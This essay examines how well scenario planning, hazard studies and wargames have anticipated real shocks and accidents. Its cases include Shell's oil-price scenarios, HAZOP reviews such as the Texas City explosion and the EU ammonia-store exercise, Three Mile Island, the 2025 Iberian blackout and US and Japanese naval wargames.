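Shell's warnings to governments had a mixed reception. The British prime minister, Edward Heath, had a policy unit headed by Victor Rothschild, who had recently retired as Shell's research director. In May 1973, five months before the embargo, the unit produced an energy report with three price scenarios. The worst had oil at $9, closer to what happened than any of Shell's own January scenarios. But the Department of Trade and Industry was forecasting that prices would fall, so Heath had two official studies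 that contradicted each other. When Davidson briefed senior officials in December, with the crisis well under way, the head of the civil service slept through most of his talk.

Some historians doubt that the scenarios mainly served to prepare Shell. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) attributes the method's standing to a growing industry of "thought leaders" who sold it to other companies. According to Turnbull, Fosbrook also questions whether Wack's scenarios affected Shell's operations at all. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021) argues that the scenarios were meant to convince managers, Western governments and the public that multinational oil companies had a lasting role. Turnbull accepts much of this, including that Wack was a keen self-promoter, but concludes from Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company.

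Shell could have sincerely expected a crisis and also hoped that talking about it would discourage governments from nationalising oil. But a company with a stake in how its audience reacts may prefer the scenarios that best serve its interests, and a scenario can succeed as lobbying without making anyone better prepared for a shock.

### 1979, 1986 and the shocks that Shell missed

Oil prices soared again in 1979, after the Iranian revolution. Jefferson says that on a transatlantic flight in March 1976 he had a hunch that the Shah of Iran would eventually fall, and that only one colleague on the scenario team agreed with him. The June 1978 scenario book included a version of the idea, a possible coup "in Saudi Arabia or Iran". The Shah fled seven months later. Jefferson calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists" who took too little notice of the danger. Most of his anecdotes reflect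 well on him, so his account should be treated with some caution. But if it is even roughly right, Shell's scenarios mentioned the possibility only in passing and gave it almost no weight, which fell far short of alerting the managing directors.

Shell did better with the oil price collapse of 1986. In November 1979, while prices were still climbing, its European planners issued a scenario called "Hard Times", in which a sharp rise led to a fall and then a modest recovery. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani, 2005) reports that the company-wide scenarios of 1982 and 1984 also allowed for a sharp drop, possibly to $18 a barrel by 1986 or 1987. The price fell from nearly $30 in late 1985 to around $10 the following summer. The planners saw tighter credit and the growing American budget deficit as a key driver, but the immediate cause was Saudi Arabia's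 decision to stop holding back output to support the price. Unlike in 1973, when they were right about the mechanism but too cautious about the price, the planners anticipated the direction and rough timing of the price change but not its mechanism.

"Hard Times" is also the best candidate for a success on all four tests. In 1981 senior refining managers were encouraging their planners to make the case for expansion, and Jefferson, by then a planner for Shell in Europe, used the scenario to talk them out of it. The scenario was dated, Jefferson applied it to a particular decision, and events bore it out, since new refineries would have opened into a weak market. However, the evidence is Jefferson's own recollection, and European demand for oil was already falling in 1981, so the expansion might have been dropped anyway. Harvard Business Review's introduction to Wack's article mentions another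 possible success from the same year. After war broke out between Iran and Iraq, other oil companies stockpiled, but Shell sold its excess oil before the glut arrived.

Neither decision meant that top managers had embraced scenarios. Wilkinson and Kupers found that in the 1980s executives largely ignored the team's scenarios of global growth and shifts in power, possibly because the planners had not listened to their concerns or had said too little about energy. Joseph Jaworski, a later head of the team, spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews with Shell executives, each lasting three or four hours. The company nearly shut down the scenario operation at least three times.

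Researchers disagree about whether Shell anticipated the end of the Cold War. Cornelius and colleagues, two of whom worked for Shell, say it anticipated the collapse of the Soviet Union. The relevant scenario, from 1982, described Central and Eastern Europe gradually opening up because it needed technology and consumer goods. Schoemaker and Phadnis say Shell failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall. A reader could defend either verdict, since the scenario described a gradual opening rather than a collapse but was much closer to what happened than an assumption that nothing would change.

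Other misses are clearer. Cornelius and colleagues concede that Shell underestimated China's rise, the new scale of terrorism and the backlash against globalisation. In both of its 1998 scenarios, Shell assumed there was no alternative to globalisation, but violent protests disrupted the world trade talks in Seattle shortly afterwards. In 2007 the team built a large model of the world's energy system to accompany its new scenarios. Within a few years, the model had failed to match the financial crisis, the American shale gas boom and Germany's faster move to renewables after the Fukushima accident.

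The financial crisis also provided the best evidence that scenario planning can help a company prepare for a shock it didn't predict. Shell's planners had used the model to trace how a deep recession would affect energy markets. Within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008, they presented scenarios of recession and recovery to Shell's executive committee. A team that has already built the tools can produce an analysis faster than one starting from nothing, but Wilkinson and Kupers don't report what the committee then did differently or how quickly rival companies reacted.

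Between 1971 and 2013, Shell completed 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios, counting updates. If each round produced only two or three scenarios, Shell wrote roughly 70 to 100 in total. The industry has a shock every few years, so several scenarios were bound to resemble something that happened, and the histories discuss the memorable ones.

### Companies that use scenarios and companies that don't

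Nobody can know how Shell would have fared in the 1970s without its scenario team, so the next best evidence comes from comparing many companies. Such evidence is scarce for a method this popular. In 2011, 65 per cent of companies expected to use scenario planning, according to a survey cited by Wilkinson and Kupers. Balarezo and Nielsen reviewed 137 articles in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (2017) and found too few large-sample studies to combine the results statistically. They judge the evidence on outcomes "insufficient" and warn that much of it comes from practitioners describing their own projects.

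In *Does Scenario Planning Affect Performance?* (2001), Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis made an early attempt to test whether scenario planning improves performance, using British water companies and IT consultancies. Scenario planning was associated with better performance on some measures but not others, and they described the study as exploratory. Britain had a few dozen water companies at most, so two or three well-run ones could create or hide a difference.

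The most favourable result comes from Rohrbeck and Kum's *Corporate Foresight and Its Impact on Firm Performance* (2018). In 2008 the researchers rated how well each large company's foresight work matched its needs, assuming that companies in volatile markets need more of it. By 2015, the companies whose foresight had matched their needs were 33 per cent more profitable than the average, and their market value had grown 200 per cent more. Foresight here includes much besides scenarios, such as scanning for new technologies, so even if the effect is real, it can't be attributed to scenario planning alone.

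Selection could produce the same figure with no effect at all. Imagine 100 companies, of which half earn 12 per cent on their capital and half earn 4 per cent, purely because of the markets they are in. The average is 8 per cent. Now suppose that 25 of the profitable companies can afford a good foresight department, but only 5 of the others can. Those 30 companies earn an average of

(25 × 12 + 5 × 4) ÷ 30 = 10.7 per cent

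which is a third above the overall average, although foresight contributed nothing. Measuring foresight in 2008 and profits in 2015 rules out the possibility that the later profits paid for the earlier foresight. It doesn't rule out that companies which were already strong in 2008 could afford foresight and simply stayed strong.

Selection can also bias a simple comparison against scenario planning, if companies turn to scenarios when they are in trouble. Balarezo and Nielsen cite a 1984 survey of 166 firms by Malaska and colleagues, in which the use of scenarios was associated with increasingly unpredictable business conditions. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of selection is stronger can't correct for it. A large company could avoid the problem by introducing scenario planning in a random half of its subsidiaries and comparing the two halves five years later.

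### When managers won't use the scenarios

Hodgkinson and Wright's *Confronting Strategic Inertia in a Top Management Team* (2002) is a rare published account of a scenario exercise that failed. They ran the exercise themselves for the senior managers of a private company, who had to confront several alternative futures, each of which could threaten the company's long-term health. The managers did not rethink their strategy. The researchers attribute this to what the psychologists Janis and Mann call defensive avoidance, in which people under stress who see no good option put off the decision, pass it to someone else or talk up the course they already favour. Hodgkinson and Wright also think the chief executive's behaviour made the avoidance worse.

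Consultants have an obvious reason to blame a failure on the client, and one company is weak evidence. Still, the explanation raises a concern about scenario planning, which relies on vivid stories to make managers less complacent. A frightening scenario may prompt some management teams to act and lead others to avoid the subject. Frith and Tapinos's 2020 review of the methods was a realist synthesis, which examines which mechanisms produce which results in which settings. That is more useful here than finding out whether scenario planning works on average, but it requires many more equally candid accounts of failure.

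Some exercises fail less visibly, when managers struggle to use the scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe managers at an American transport company who had spirited discussions about the future of electric trucks but were then reluctant to show their scenarios to the top executives. One engineer worried that they would "come across as fiction". At a city water utility, most operational managers did not know what to do with the scenarios the planning team gave them, and when someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people were interested. Wack had anticipated this problem in his second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), which he opened by recalling a futurist whose six scenarios he had found beautifully written but "impenetrable".

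Schoemaker and Phadnis now say that scenario planning is seldom enough by itself, and they recommend five practices to go with it. The first is a flexible strategy, such as building a new plant in stages in case demand disappoints. The second is monitoring the outside world for signs of change, as the US Defense Logistics Agency did with a panel of 15 experts who reviewed about 20 signals every quarter. The agency noticed early that businesses were adopting radio tags more slowly, and adjusted its logistics plans sooner. The other three are an organisation that can change course quickly, managers who know the common traps in decision-making, and strong leadership.

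Their main success story is the chemical producer Alchemy, which tested its Asian supply chain strategy against four scenarios in about 2011. By mid-2014, the projects that made sense in most of the scenarios had advanced smoothly, and the company was suspending those that suited only one. This is better evidence that a company used its scenarios than anything from Shell before October 1973, because someone checked on the projects three years later. It doesn't show that Alchemy coped better with a shock than it would have without the scenarios.

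The longer list of requirements is sensible advice, but it makes the method harder to test. A company with flexible plans, good intelligence and capable leaders would probably handle most surprises well without scenarios. When a company that uses scenarios handles a surprise badly, its advisers can nearly always find that one of the other five practices was missing.

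## How often do hazard studies miss the accident that happens?

Engineers who search a plant for hazards have advantages that Shell's planners lacked. They work from drawings, the equipment obeys known physics, and other companies have run similar plants for decades. If writing scenarios works anywhere, it should work here. Engineers usually foresee the kind of accident that happens, such as a toxic leak, a melted reactor core or a national blackout. They are much worse at foreseeing how it comes about, and their estimates of how likely it is can differ by a factor of thousands.

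### One row of a HAZOP

Suppose a HAZOP team is studying a large refrigerated tank that ships fill with liquid ammonia. The team takes the level in the tank, applies the guideword "more" and asks what could make the level too high. It might write this (invented) entry:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Deviation | More level in the tank |
| Cause | Level gauge sticks, so the operator keeps pumping |
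| Consequence | Tank overfills, pressure rises, relief valve opens |
| Safeguards | High-level alarm, relief valve |
| Recommendation | Test the alarm every year |

The team could have left something out of almost every line of the row, even though it looks finished. A pipeline might be filling the tank at the same time as the ship, which would be a second cause. The alarm may take its reading from the stuck gauge, so it would fail when the operator needs it. The listed consequence ends at the relief valve, but the ammonia released there could drift towards the control room. The team has also assumed an ordinary delivery, but somebody might be refilling the tank after maintenance with the alarm still disconnected.

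These are familiar mistakes. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' list of ten, *PHAs Common Misses Significant Risks*, starts with stopping the analysis at overpressure and overlooking where a relief valve discharges. The consultancy Primatech warns that teams who pick their deviations by rote from a standard set will probably miss important ones. A team with several hundred rows left to complete will be tempted to pick them that way.

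### How complete are the studies?

Taylor (2017) notes in *Automated HAZOP revisited* that HAZOP is now almost universally accepted, but the share of accidents that HAZOP teams foresee is hard to measure. A researcher would have to collect many studies, wait for accidents at the same plants and check which accidents the teams had described. Companies seldom publish their studies, and a plant may run for decades without a serious accident. Most of the evidence therefore comes from working back from accidents.

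Kaszniak (2009), in *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses*, reviewed past investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). "Process hazard analysis" is the American term for HAZOP and similar methods, which US regulators have required for many dangerous processes since the early 1990s. Kaszniak, who worked for the board, concluded that companies repeatedly misapplied the methods, leaving hazards "undetected or unappreciated".

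The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, one of the board's best-known cases, resembles the ammonia example. Workers restarting a unit pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for about three hours while almost none flowed out. The tower overfilled, its relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a vent stack. Vapour from the liquid exploded and killed 15 people. BP's hazard analyses of the unit had not properly examined what would happen if the tower overfilled.

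That accident happened during a startup, where consultants say most studies are weakest. In *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, Tew and Bridges (2017) estimate that most analyses address less than 10 per cent of the hazards of startup, shutdown and maintenance on a running plant, and that fewer than about 30 per cent of analyses deal with damage from causes such as corrosion and vibration. They work for a company that is paid to run hazard studies, so they have an interest in finding other people's studies inadequate. Still, a team that works through a drawing of the plant in normal operation will not list the hazards of a valve that is open only just after a repair.

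Their company, the Process Improvement Institute, is much more positive about its own work. It reports having led many thousands of HAZOPs, and says that when the team is competent, the drawings are up to date and the study includes startup, "the accidents that do occur can be found in the HAZOP report". It says that when a study did miss an accident, the client had usually refused to consider startup. These claims come from a vendor that also decides what counts as a match. Even if they are true, identifying those accidents in advance did not prevent them.

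Accident investigators probably get too poor an impression of hazard studies, because they see only the accidents that still happen. Suppose a plant has 100 equally likely ways of having a serious accident, and a good team finds 95 of them and recommends safeguards that make each of those ten times rarer. If each route originally produced accidents at a rate of 1 unit, the 95 known routes now produce 9.5 units in total and the 5 unknown ones produce 5. About a third of the accidents (5 out of 14.5) will then come from routes the team missed, although it found 95 per cent of all the routes.

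Some accidents are missed because nobody was required to do a hazard study. In 2013, an explosion at a fertiliser store in West, Texas, killed twelve volunteer firefighters and several other people. The chemical that exploded, fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, was not on regulators' list of highly hazardous chemicals. Drawing up that list was in effect the first hazard study, and it left this chemical out. According to CSB's *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management*, the board responded by recommending that regulators add it.

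Experts disagree about whether better teams would solve the problem. Feltoe (2013), in *HAZOP failure*, holds the study leader mainly responsible for quality, but accepts that a badly organised company can spoil a good leader's work. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues (2017), in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, think the problem goes beyond the team. They call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and argue that only an approach covering equipment, people and procedures as one system can be complete. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues similarly against HAZOP, fault trees and probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers designed for plants with far fewer computers. She proposes looking for unsafe interactions between parts that may all be working as designed.

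If Feltoe is right, companies need better training and more time, but if Leveson is right, even a perfectly run HAZOP will miss accidents in which nothing breaks. We can't use the studies of misapplication to determine who is right, because when a team skipped startup, we don't know what a diligent team would have found.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

Another way to test hazard studies is to give several competent teams the same plant and compare their answers. The European Union funded one such exercise on an ammonia store. According to its research database, CORDIS, one aim was to find out where the uncertainties came from and how large they were. The EU then funded another exercise, ASSURANCE, from 1998 to 2001. Its seven teams included Britain's Health and Safety Executive and research institutes in France, the Netherlands and Finland. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis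 of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares their results.

The plant was real and had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and connections for ships, trucks and a pipeline. The teams received the same documents, visited the site together and shared the answers to their questions. Some teams then started from a major release and worked down to its causes, some used HAZOP or similar methods to work up from small deviations, and some went through the plant with checklists of places where ammonia could escape.

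Despite this variety, all seven teams identified the most important hazardous events, although their scenarios differed substantially in detail. This is the best evidence here that trained engineers with good documents find the main dangers of a familiar kind of plant. But the teams were looking for events worth including in a risk calculation, and Lauridsen and colleagues warn that applying the finding to accident prevention would be misleading, because the methods differ greatly in how well they find hazards and the measures that would prevent them. The exercise also left out a detailed analysis of human and managerial factors. And since the plant hadn't had a major accident to check the lists against, the exercise couldn't show whether all seven teams had missed the same hazard.

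The teams agreed much less about how often things would go wrong. Each estimated the yearly frequency of a set of common scenarios, and six of them did so with numbers:

| Event | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | once in 270 years | once in 6.7 million years | about 25,000 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | once in 170 years | once in 240,000 years | about 1,400 |
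| Refrigerated tank ruptures | once in 1 million years | once in 100 million years | 100 |
| A particular 4-inch pipe breaks | once in 1,400 years | once in 17,000 years | about 12 |

Many of the reasons were mundane. For that 4-inch pipe, one team counted 5 metres of pipe and two others counted 1,500. Only some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe was empty. They took failure rates from different databases, or took different numbers from the same one. Their estimates of the consequences also varied. If a ship's tank ruptured, one team estimated that the gas would reach a given concentration up to 65 metres away, while another estimated up to 10 kilometres.

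One team's calculation for the refrigerated tank is short enough to follow. A concrete wall surrounds the steel tank and would normally catch a spill. The team estimated that excess pressure would rupture the tank once in a million years, and that in 4 per cent of ruptures ammonia would spill outside the wall. The event tree therefore has two branches:

- the tank ruptures and the wall holds: 0.000001 × 0.96 = 0.00000096 a year
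- the tank ruptures and ammonia gets out: 0.000001 × 0.04 = 0.00000004 a year, or once in 25 million years

The team left out mechanical failure of the tank, which it judged insignificant because of the double wall. Two other teams estimated that mechanical failure would happen once in two million years. Adding it to the tree would raise the frequency of a spill outside the wall by half, which hardly matters for a risk this small. A cause that breaks the tank and the wall together would matter far more, and leaving it out would not make the result look any less precise. If an earthquake strong enough to do that came once in a million years (an invented figure), the 4 per cent would not apply to it, and the spill would be 26 times as frequent.

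The teams agreed more closely on how to rank the dangers. All six teams that calculated probabilities ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely accident, and most ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm as the most likely. A company deciding what to fix could have used any of the six lists. The seventh team counted how many safety barriers would have to fail, without considering how reliable each one was. It ranked the tank rupture among the most likely accidents and the unloading arm accident among the least likely.

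But a town council deciding how close to the plant people may live needs the actual numbers, and Lauridsen and colleagues found that its decision could depend heavily on which team it hired. The council would probably not realise this from one team's report. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, individual teams gave error ranges significantly narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates.

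### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In the nuclear industry, a major hazard study can be compared with an accident that followed it. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed the Reactor Safety Study (usually called by its report number, WASH-1400) for the NRC. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants, and it examined two American reactors in detail. On 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted.

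Until 1975, regulators worried mostly about the sudden break of a very large pipe. Rasmussen's team concluded that small leaks and ordinary disturbances contributed more to the risk. It expected a small pipe break about once in 1,000 years of operating a reactor, about ten times as often as a large one. It also found that mistakes by operators and maintenance workers added substantially to the risk. Its event trees included a branch for a relief valve that opens during a disturbance and then fails to close.

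The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck open. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light indicated only that the valve had been signalled to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Emergency pumps started automatically, as they should have, but the operators saw a high water level on one instrument, thought the system was getting too full, and reduced the flow from the pumps. The core then overheated.

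Rasmussen's team had not modelled that last step. The human errors it included were mostly things people forgot or did wrongly, such as leaving a valve closed after a test. It had no branch for a trained crew that misunderstands what is happening and deliberately turns down working safety equipment. A HAZOP team would also have had difficulty foreseeing this, because the operators were following their training, which had taught them to stop the system from filling up completely.

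The study also did not examine a reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, which came from a different manufacturer than the two it covered and had a relief valve that opened much more often in routine disturbances. In 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had made the same mistake with a stuck valve, at low power and without damaging the core. An incident report showing the branch missing from the study was therefore available by 1979.

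How well the study had estimated the accident's likelihood depends on which of its figures one uses. Its headline estimate was one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. American reactors had accumulated roughly 400 reactor-years by 1979, so the chance of a melt in that time would have been about 2 per cent. That makes the accident surprising, though one accident can't prove the estimate wrong. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate, however, concluded from the study's own figures that an accident like this one should have been expected by then. Both conclusions can hold if the leak was likely and the model left out only the operators' reaction.

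In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but found that the team had greatly understated its uncertainty, as the European teams later did. The NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident. Some people took this as a reason to ignore the whole study, including the part about small leaks. The people in charge had the relevant scenario and made little use of it, as happened later with the warnings about tsunamis at Fukushima and frozen power stations in Texas.

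### Europe's electricity crisis scenarios

*Regulation (EU) 2019/941* (2019) requires ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, to identify the most relevant regional electricity crisis scenarios. Governments then use these to write national scenarios and plans. The scenarios must consider at least extreme natural hazards, the consequences of attacks and fuel shortages, and accidents that go beyond the normal safety standard, N-1, which requires a grid to keep running after it loses any single component.

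ENTSO-E finished its first list in September 2020. Eurelectric, the electricity industry's association, reports in its presentation *Regulation (EU) 2019/941* (2020) that the list contained 31 scenarios, which 26 countries rated for likelihood and severity. Most of the 15 highest-ranked scenarios involved weather, cyberattacks or physical attacks. Only one was a technical failure, the loss of computer systems. ENTSO-E completed a second round, with a revised method, in September 2024.

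Seven months later, at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the first blackout ever caused by excessive voltage.

Grid operators keep voltage within limits by controlling reactive power. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage. Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage. In Spain that morning, many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power only in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have, and the rules set no financial penalty for this. Staff had to connect the shunt reactors by hand.

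Around noon the grid began to oscillate. The operators calmed it with measures they had agreed with their French colleagues. These measures reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage, though it was still within limits. The voltage had sometimes been low during the oscillations, so staff had disconnected some shunt reactors. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected.

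Then generators began to disconnect. The first 355 megawatts were lost at 12:32:57 in Granada, where the protection on a transformer tripped. Those generators stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further, and 19 seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz. A further 928 megawatts followed within about a second. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. Automatic systems cut off customers, as they are designed to do when there is too little power, but this could not stop a collapse caused by too much voltage. The first three losses came to about 2,000 megawatts, or 8 per cent of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain lost, according to the trade publication Digital Substation.

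### Was the blackout on the list?

Grid operators had anticipated Spain's 2025 blackout in the broadest sense, since they knew that a total blackout could happen. Two years earlier, Duvison and Domínguez (2023), who worked in the Spanish electricity sector, wrote that one was always possible but not highly probable. The closest precedent they could find on the Spanish mainland dated from 1977.

A more specific scenario also came fairly close. Cyprus's energy regulator, CERA, publishes full descriptions of its scenarios, many of which follow ENTSO-E's. CERA (2020) already listed one called "simultaneous multiple failures". *Identification of National Electricity Crisis Scenarios for Cyprus* (CERA, 2025) describes a version in which several generators trip in close succession, voltage may go beyond its limits, and a cascade of disconnections can end in a blackout. On a generous reading, this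 describes what happened on 28 April.

But the official scenario, which CERA issued about two months after the blackout, still describes a different kind of collapse. The Cypriot generators fail "independently of one another", most likely in bad weather, whereas in Spain each disconnection helped to cause the next, on a sunny spring day. In the scenario, the failures cause a shortage of electricity and a falling frequency, for which the remedy is to disconnect customers. Spain and Portugal tried that remedy and it didn't work.

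Portugal's own list was further from what happened. The *Risk-preparedness Plan for the Portuguese Electricity Sector* (2023), from the country's energy directorate, DGEG, has 12 national scenarios, including an earthquake, a pandemic, forest fires and the failure of a gas terminal. None is a technical failure of the grid. The directorate had left out any regional scenario that did not apply to Portugal or whose expected severity was negligible. The detailed sheets for each scenario are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any of them mentions voltage, but they seem unlikely to cover a grid collapse.

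The scenarios covered the outcome and partly covered the general pattern of cascading failures, but neither the Cypriot text nor the public Portuguese list covered a collapse driven by rising voltage. The level of detail determines what a scenario is useful for. "Total blackout" is enough for planning how to restart the grid, but only a scenario about rising voltage would have given anyone a reason to automate the shunt reactors or check the settings at which generators disconnect.

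The restart went reasonably well, taking about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. The two countries' grid operators had an agreement to help each other after a total blackout, which may be an example of preparation that works whatever the cause. But little of the credit for the agreement should go to the scenarios, because the Portuguese plan describes it as part of the grid operator's existing restoration plan, not as a response to any of the 12 scenarios.

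Before the panel had reached its conclusions, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council and the European Parliament* (2025) criticised how countries had applied the law. It found the scenario descriptions in most national plans "rather superficial" and the tests of those plans limited at best. It also noted that routine week-ahead forecasts assess whether each country will have enough electricity, but not whether the flows on its grid could set off a cascade. On 28 April there was no shortage of electricity until the generators disconnected.

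The law may have steered officials towards shortages. It names storms, attacks and lack of fuel, so they started from things that could happen to a grid. A HAZOP team would have started from the grid's own quantities, and "more voltage" would have been one of the first rows in its table. Engineers could have filled in much of that row in advance, because the fixed settings of the wind and solar plants and the manual switching of the reactors were ordinary features of the Spanish system. It is less certain that they would have traced the consequences as far as a national blackout. The panel found no single root cause and described the event as a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (quoted by Maturana and Blackburn, 2026, for Euronews). A team working through one deviation at a time could easily have written "generator disconnects", listed load shedding as the safeguard, and moved on to the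 next row.

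## Have wargames and intelligence exercises foreseen what happened?

Unlike a HAZOP team examining a valve, armed forces and intelligence services have to anticipate people who hide their plans and change them. Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, thought wargames had done this almost perfectly. In *An Address to Naval War College*, Nimitz (1960) praised the training he had received as a student at the college in Newport, Rhode Island. He said students there had gamed the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the Kamikaze". Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, calls this a ringing endorsement, but an essay from the Hoover Institution calls it part of a myth.

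### What the Newport games covered

Between the world wars, students at Newport played both sides, usually the US fleet (Blue) against the Japanese (Orange). In the large games, opposing commanders sat apart and each handed in a tracing of where his ships would go. Staff copied the tracings onto a master chart and told the players only what they could have seen. If the fleets met, the fight could move to a game board, where each turn stood for three minutes and umpires worked out the damage from detailed rules. Each year ended with a month-long "Big Game", usually based on the real plan for war with Japan.

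Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that these games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the American victory, but says the college did not predict the war in detail. The Navy's history office commissioned the book, but Friedman examined all the surviving games of the senior course and openly discusses what they left out.

| What happened in the war | What students had played |
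|---|---|
| Battles between aircraft carriers | Many |
| Japanese torpedo attacks at night | Many |
| Surprise attack on Pearl Harbor | None that survives; the closest was a submarine attack on the fleet in California |
| Long fight for Guadalcanal to protect Australia | None |
| Submarine campaign against Japanese merchant ships | Small raids only |
| Radar directing fighters | None |
| Kamikaze attacks | None, though mass air attacks were common |

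That is good coverage of the kinds of fighting and much poorer coverage of the war's main events. It doesn't support "absolutely nothing".

The Americans who played Orange, the Japanese side, got a surprising amount right. Friedman attributes this to the relative size of the two fleets. Naval officers of the time assumed that a battle fleet's strength grew with the square of its numbers, so Japan's 9 battleships against America's 15 gave a strength ratio of 81 to 225. Any sensible Orange player would therefore try to wear down the American fleet with aircraft, submarines and night attacks before risking a big battle, as the real Japanese navy planned to do.

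The method failed where the Japanese made choices that Americans wouldn't have made. The games had shown that both sides would lose huge numbers of aircraft, so the US Navy trained many more pilots and wrongly assumed that Japan was doing the same. By the summer of 1944 Japan's carriers had almost no skilled pilots left, but Nimitz didn't know this and told Admiral Halsey to treat them as his main target. In October the Japanese used the carriers as bait, and Halsey left the landing he was covering at Leyte Gulf to chase them. The shortage of pilots also made suicide attacks seem rational. The failure to foresee those attacks, the one exception Nimitz allowed, was therefore part of a larger mistake that had also affected his orders to Halsey.

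Pearl Harbor was missing for a different reason. The college taught players to weigh likely gains against likely losses, and under its rules an alert defence would have inflicted severe losses on such an attack. Japanese planners met the same problem in their own game. According to Caffrey, the officers playing the Americans spotted the approaching carriers and inflicted heavy losses, so the planners changed the plan and played it again with much better results. The planners clearly acted on the game, but it did not include politics, so they learned nothing from it about how the American public would react.

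Caffrey reports a detail that makes Nimitz's statement harder to interpret. American intelligence about Japanese weapons was poor, so the faculty gave Orange different strengths and weaknesses in each game. One year its torpedoes were deadly, and another year they were feeble. A few months into the war, Nimitz sent two officers back to Newport to find out whether any of the games had been right, and they found two that came close to current intelligence. If that account is accurate, most of the games were wrong about the Japanese navy by design, and nobody could have picked out the right ones in advance. (Friedman describes rules meant to simulate reality as closely as possible, which is hard to square with this.)

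Varying the enemy makes sense if the aim is to teach officers to find out what they are facing before committing themselves. Jon Scott Logel, a professor at the college, writes for the Hoover Institution that the games succeeded by forming "habits of mind" rather than by prediction. He reads John Lillard's history *Playing War* (2014) similarly, as an account of how the games educated officers.

### What the games changed

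The Newport games left records linking an exercise to a decision, which Shell's scenarios mostly lack. In a 1922 game, a student, Roscoe MacFall, arranged the fleet in a circle instead of the usual columns, so that it could turn quickly and defend itself from every side. Nimitz, a fellow student, later persuaded the fleet to try it. The circle was a standard formation by 1930 and turned out to suit carriers very well.

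The Big Game of 1933 had larger consequences. The war plan was to steam straight across the Pacific to relieve the Philippines. Blue won the battle, as it usually did, but Captain van Auken, who evaluated the game, found that most of the American battleships had damage below the waterline and that the nearest place to repair them was Hawaii. The Japanese could go home to their dockyards, while the American ships would sit at anchor with their pumps running until they sank. In the Hoover Institution's webinar *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Friedman explains that van Auken's report went to the head of the Navy, who changed the plan to a step-by-step advance that would seize bases on the way. The Marines developed landing techniques for this advance, and the Navy broadly followed the new plan in the war of 1943–45.

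The effect on the war is less certain. Japan sank or disabled much of the battleship fleet on the first day, which would have ruled out a dash to Manila anyway. But landing craft and trained troops take years to produce, and the Navy had a head start on both. Caffrey notes that early landings such as Tarawa still didn't go as the games had indicated, and that the Marines had bought "not quite the right equipment", though it was close enough to fix.

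By December 1941 all but one of the Navy's admirals had graduated from the college, so they can't be compared with a group of admirals who lacked the training. Friedman compares navies instead. Neither the British nor the Japanese thought through a long Pacific campaign, and both suffered for it. But three navies are a small sample, and the American one also had by far the largest industry behind it.

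Some of the lessons never reached the fleet. Players had repeatedly seen Orange attack at night with torpedoes, but the peacetime Navy did little night training because it was dangerous. In 1942 Japanese ships inflicted heavy losses in night battles around the Solomon Islands. The college had also lost much of its influence after 1933, when the Navy moved it from the office of its chief into the school system.

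### Midway and Millennium Challenge

Japan's games before the Battle of Midway are the standard example of an organisation refusing to accept what its wargames showed. Yet the Japanese navy took wargaming seriously. German officers had introduced the practice, and CIMSEC's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* notes that Japanese naval leaders credited it with their success against Russia in 1904–05. In February 1942 the navy gamed an offensive towards India, disliked the result and dropped the idea.

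In early May the commanders gathered on the battleship *Yamato* to rehearse the capture of Midway, with Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki presiding. In the game, American bombers from the island attacked the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and got nine hits, enough to sink *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki reduced the hits to three, which saved *Akagi*. *Kaga* still counted as sunk, but it was back in play for the next game. A month later American aircraft sank both ships and two other carriers.

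The Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021), by curator Rob Doane, defends Ugaki's ruling. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs at the carriers from high altitude and all of them missed, while dive bombers did the damage. The dice had produced the right outcome through the wrong kind of attack, and Ugaki had estimated the effect of high-level bombing more accurately than the umpire.

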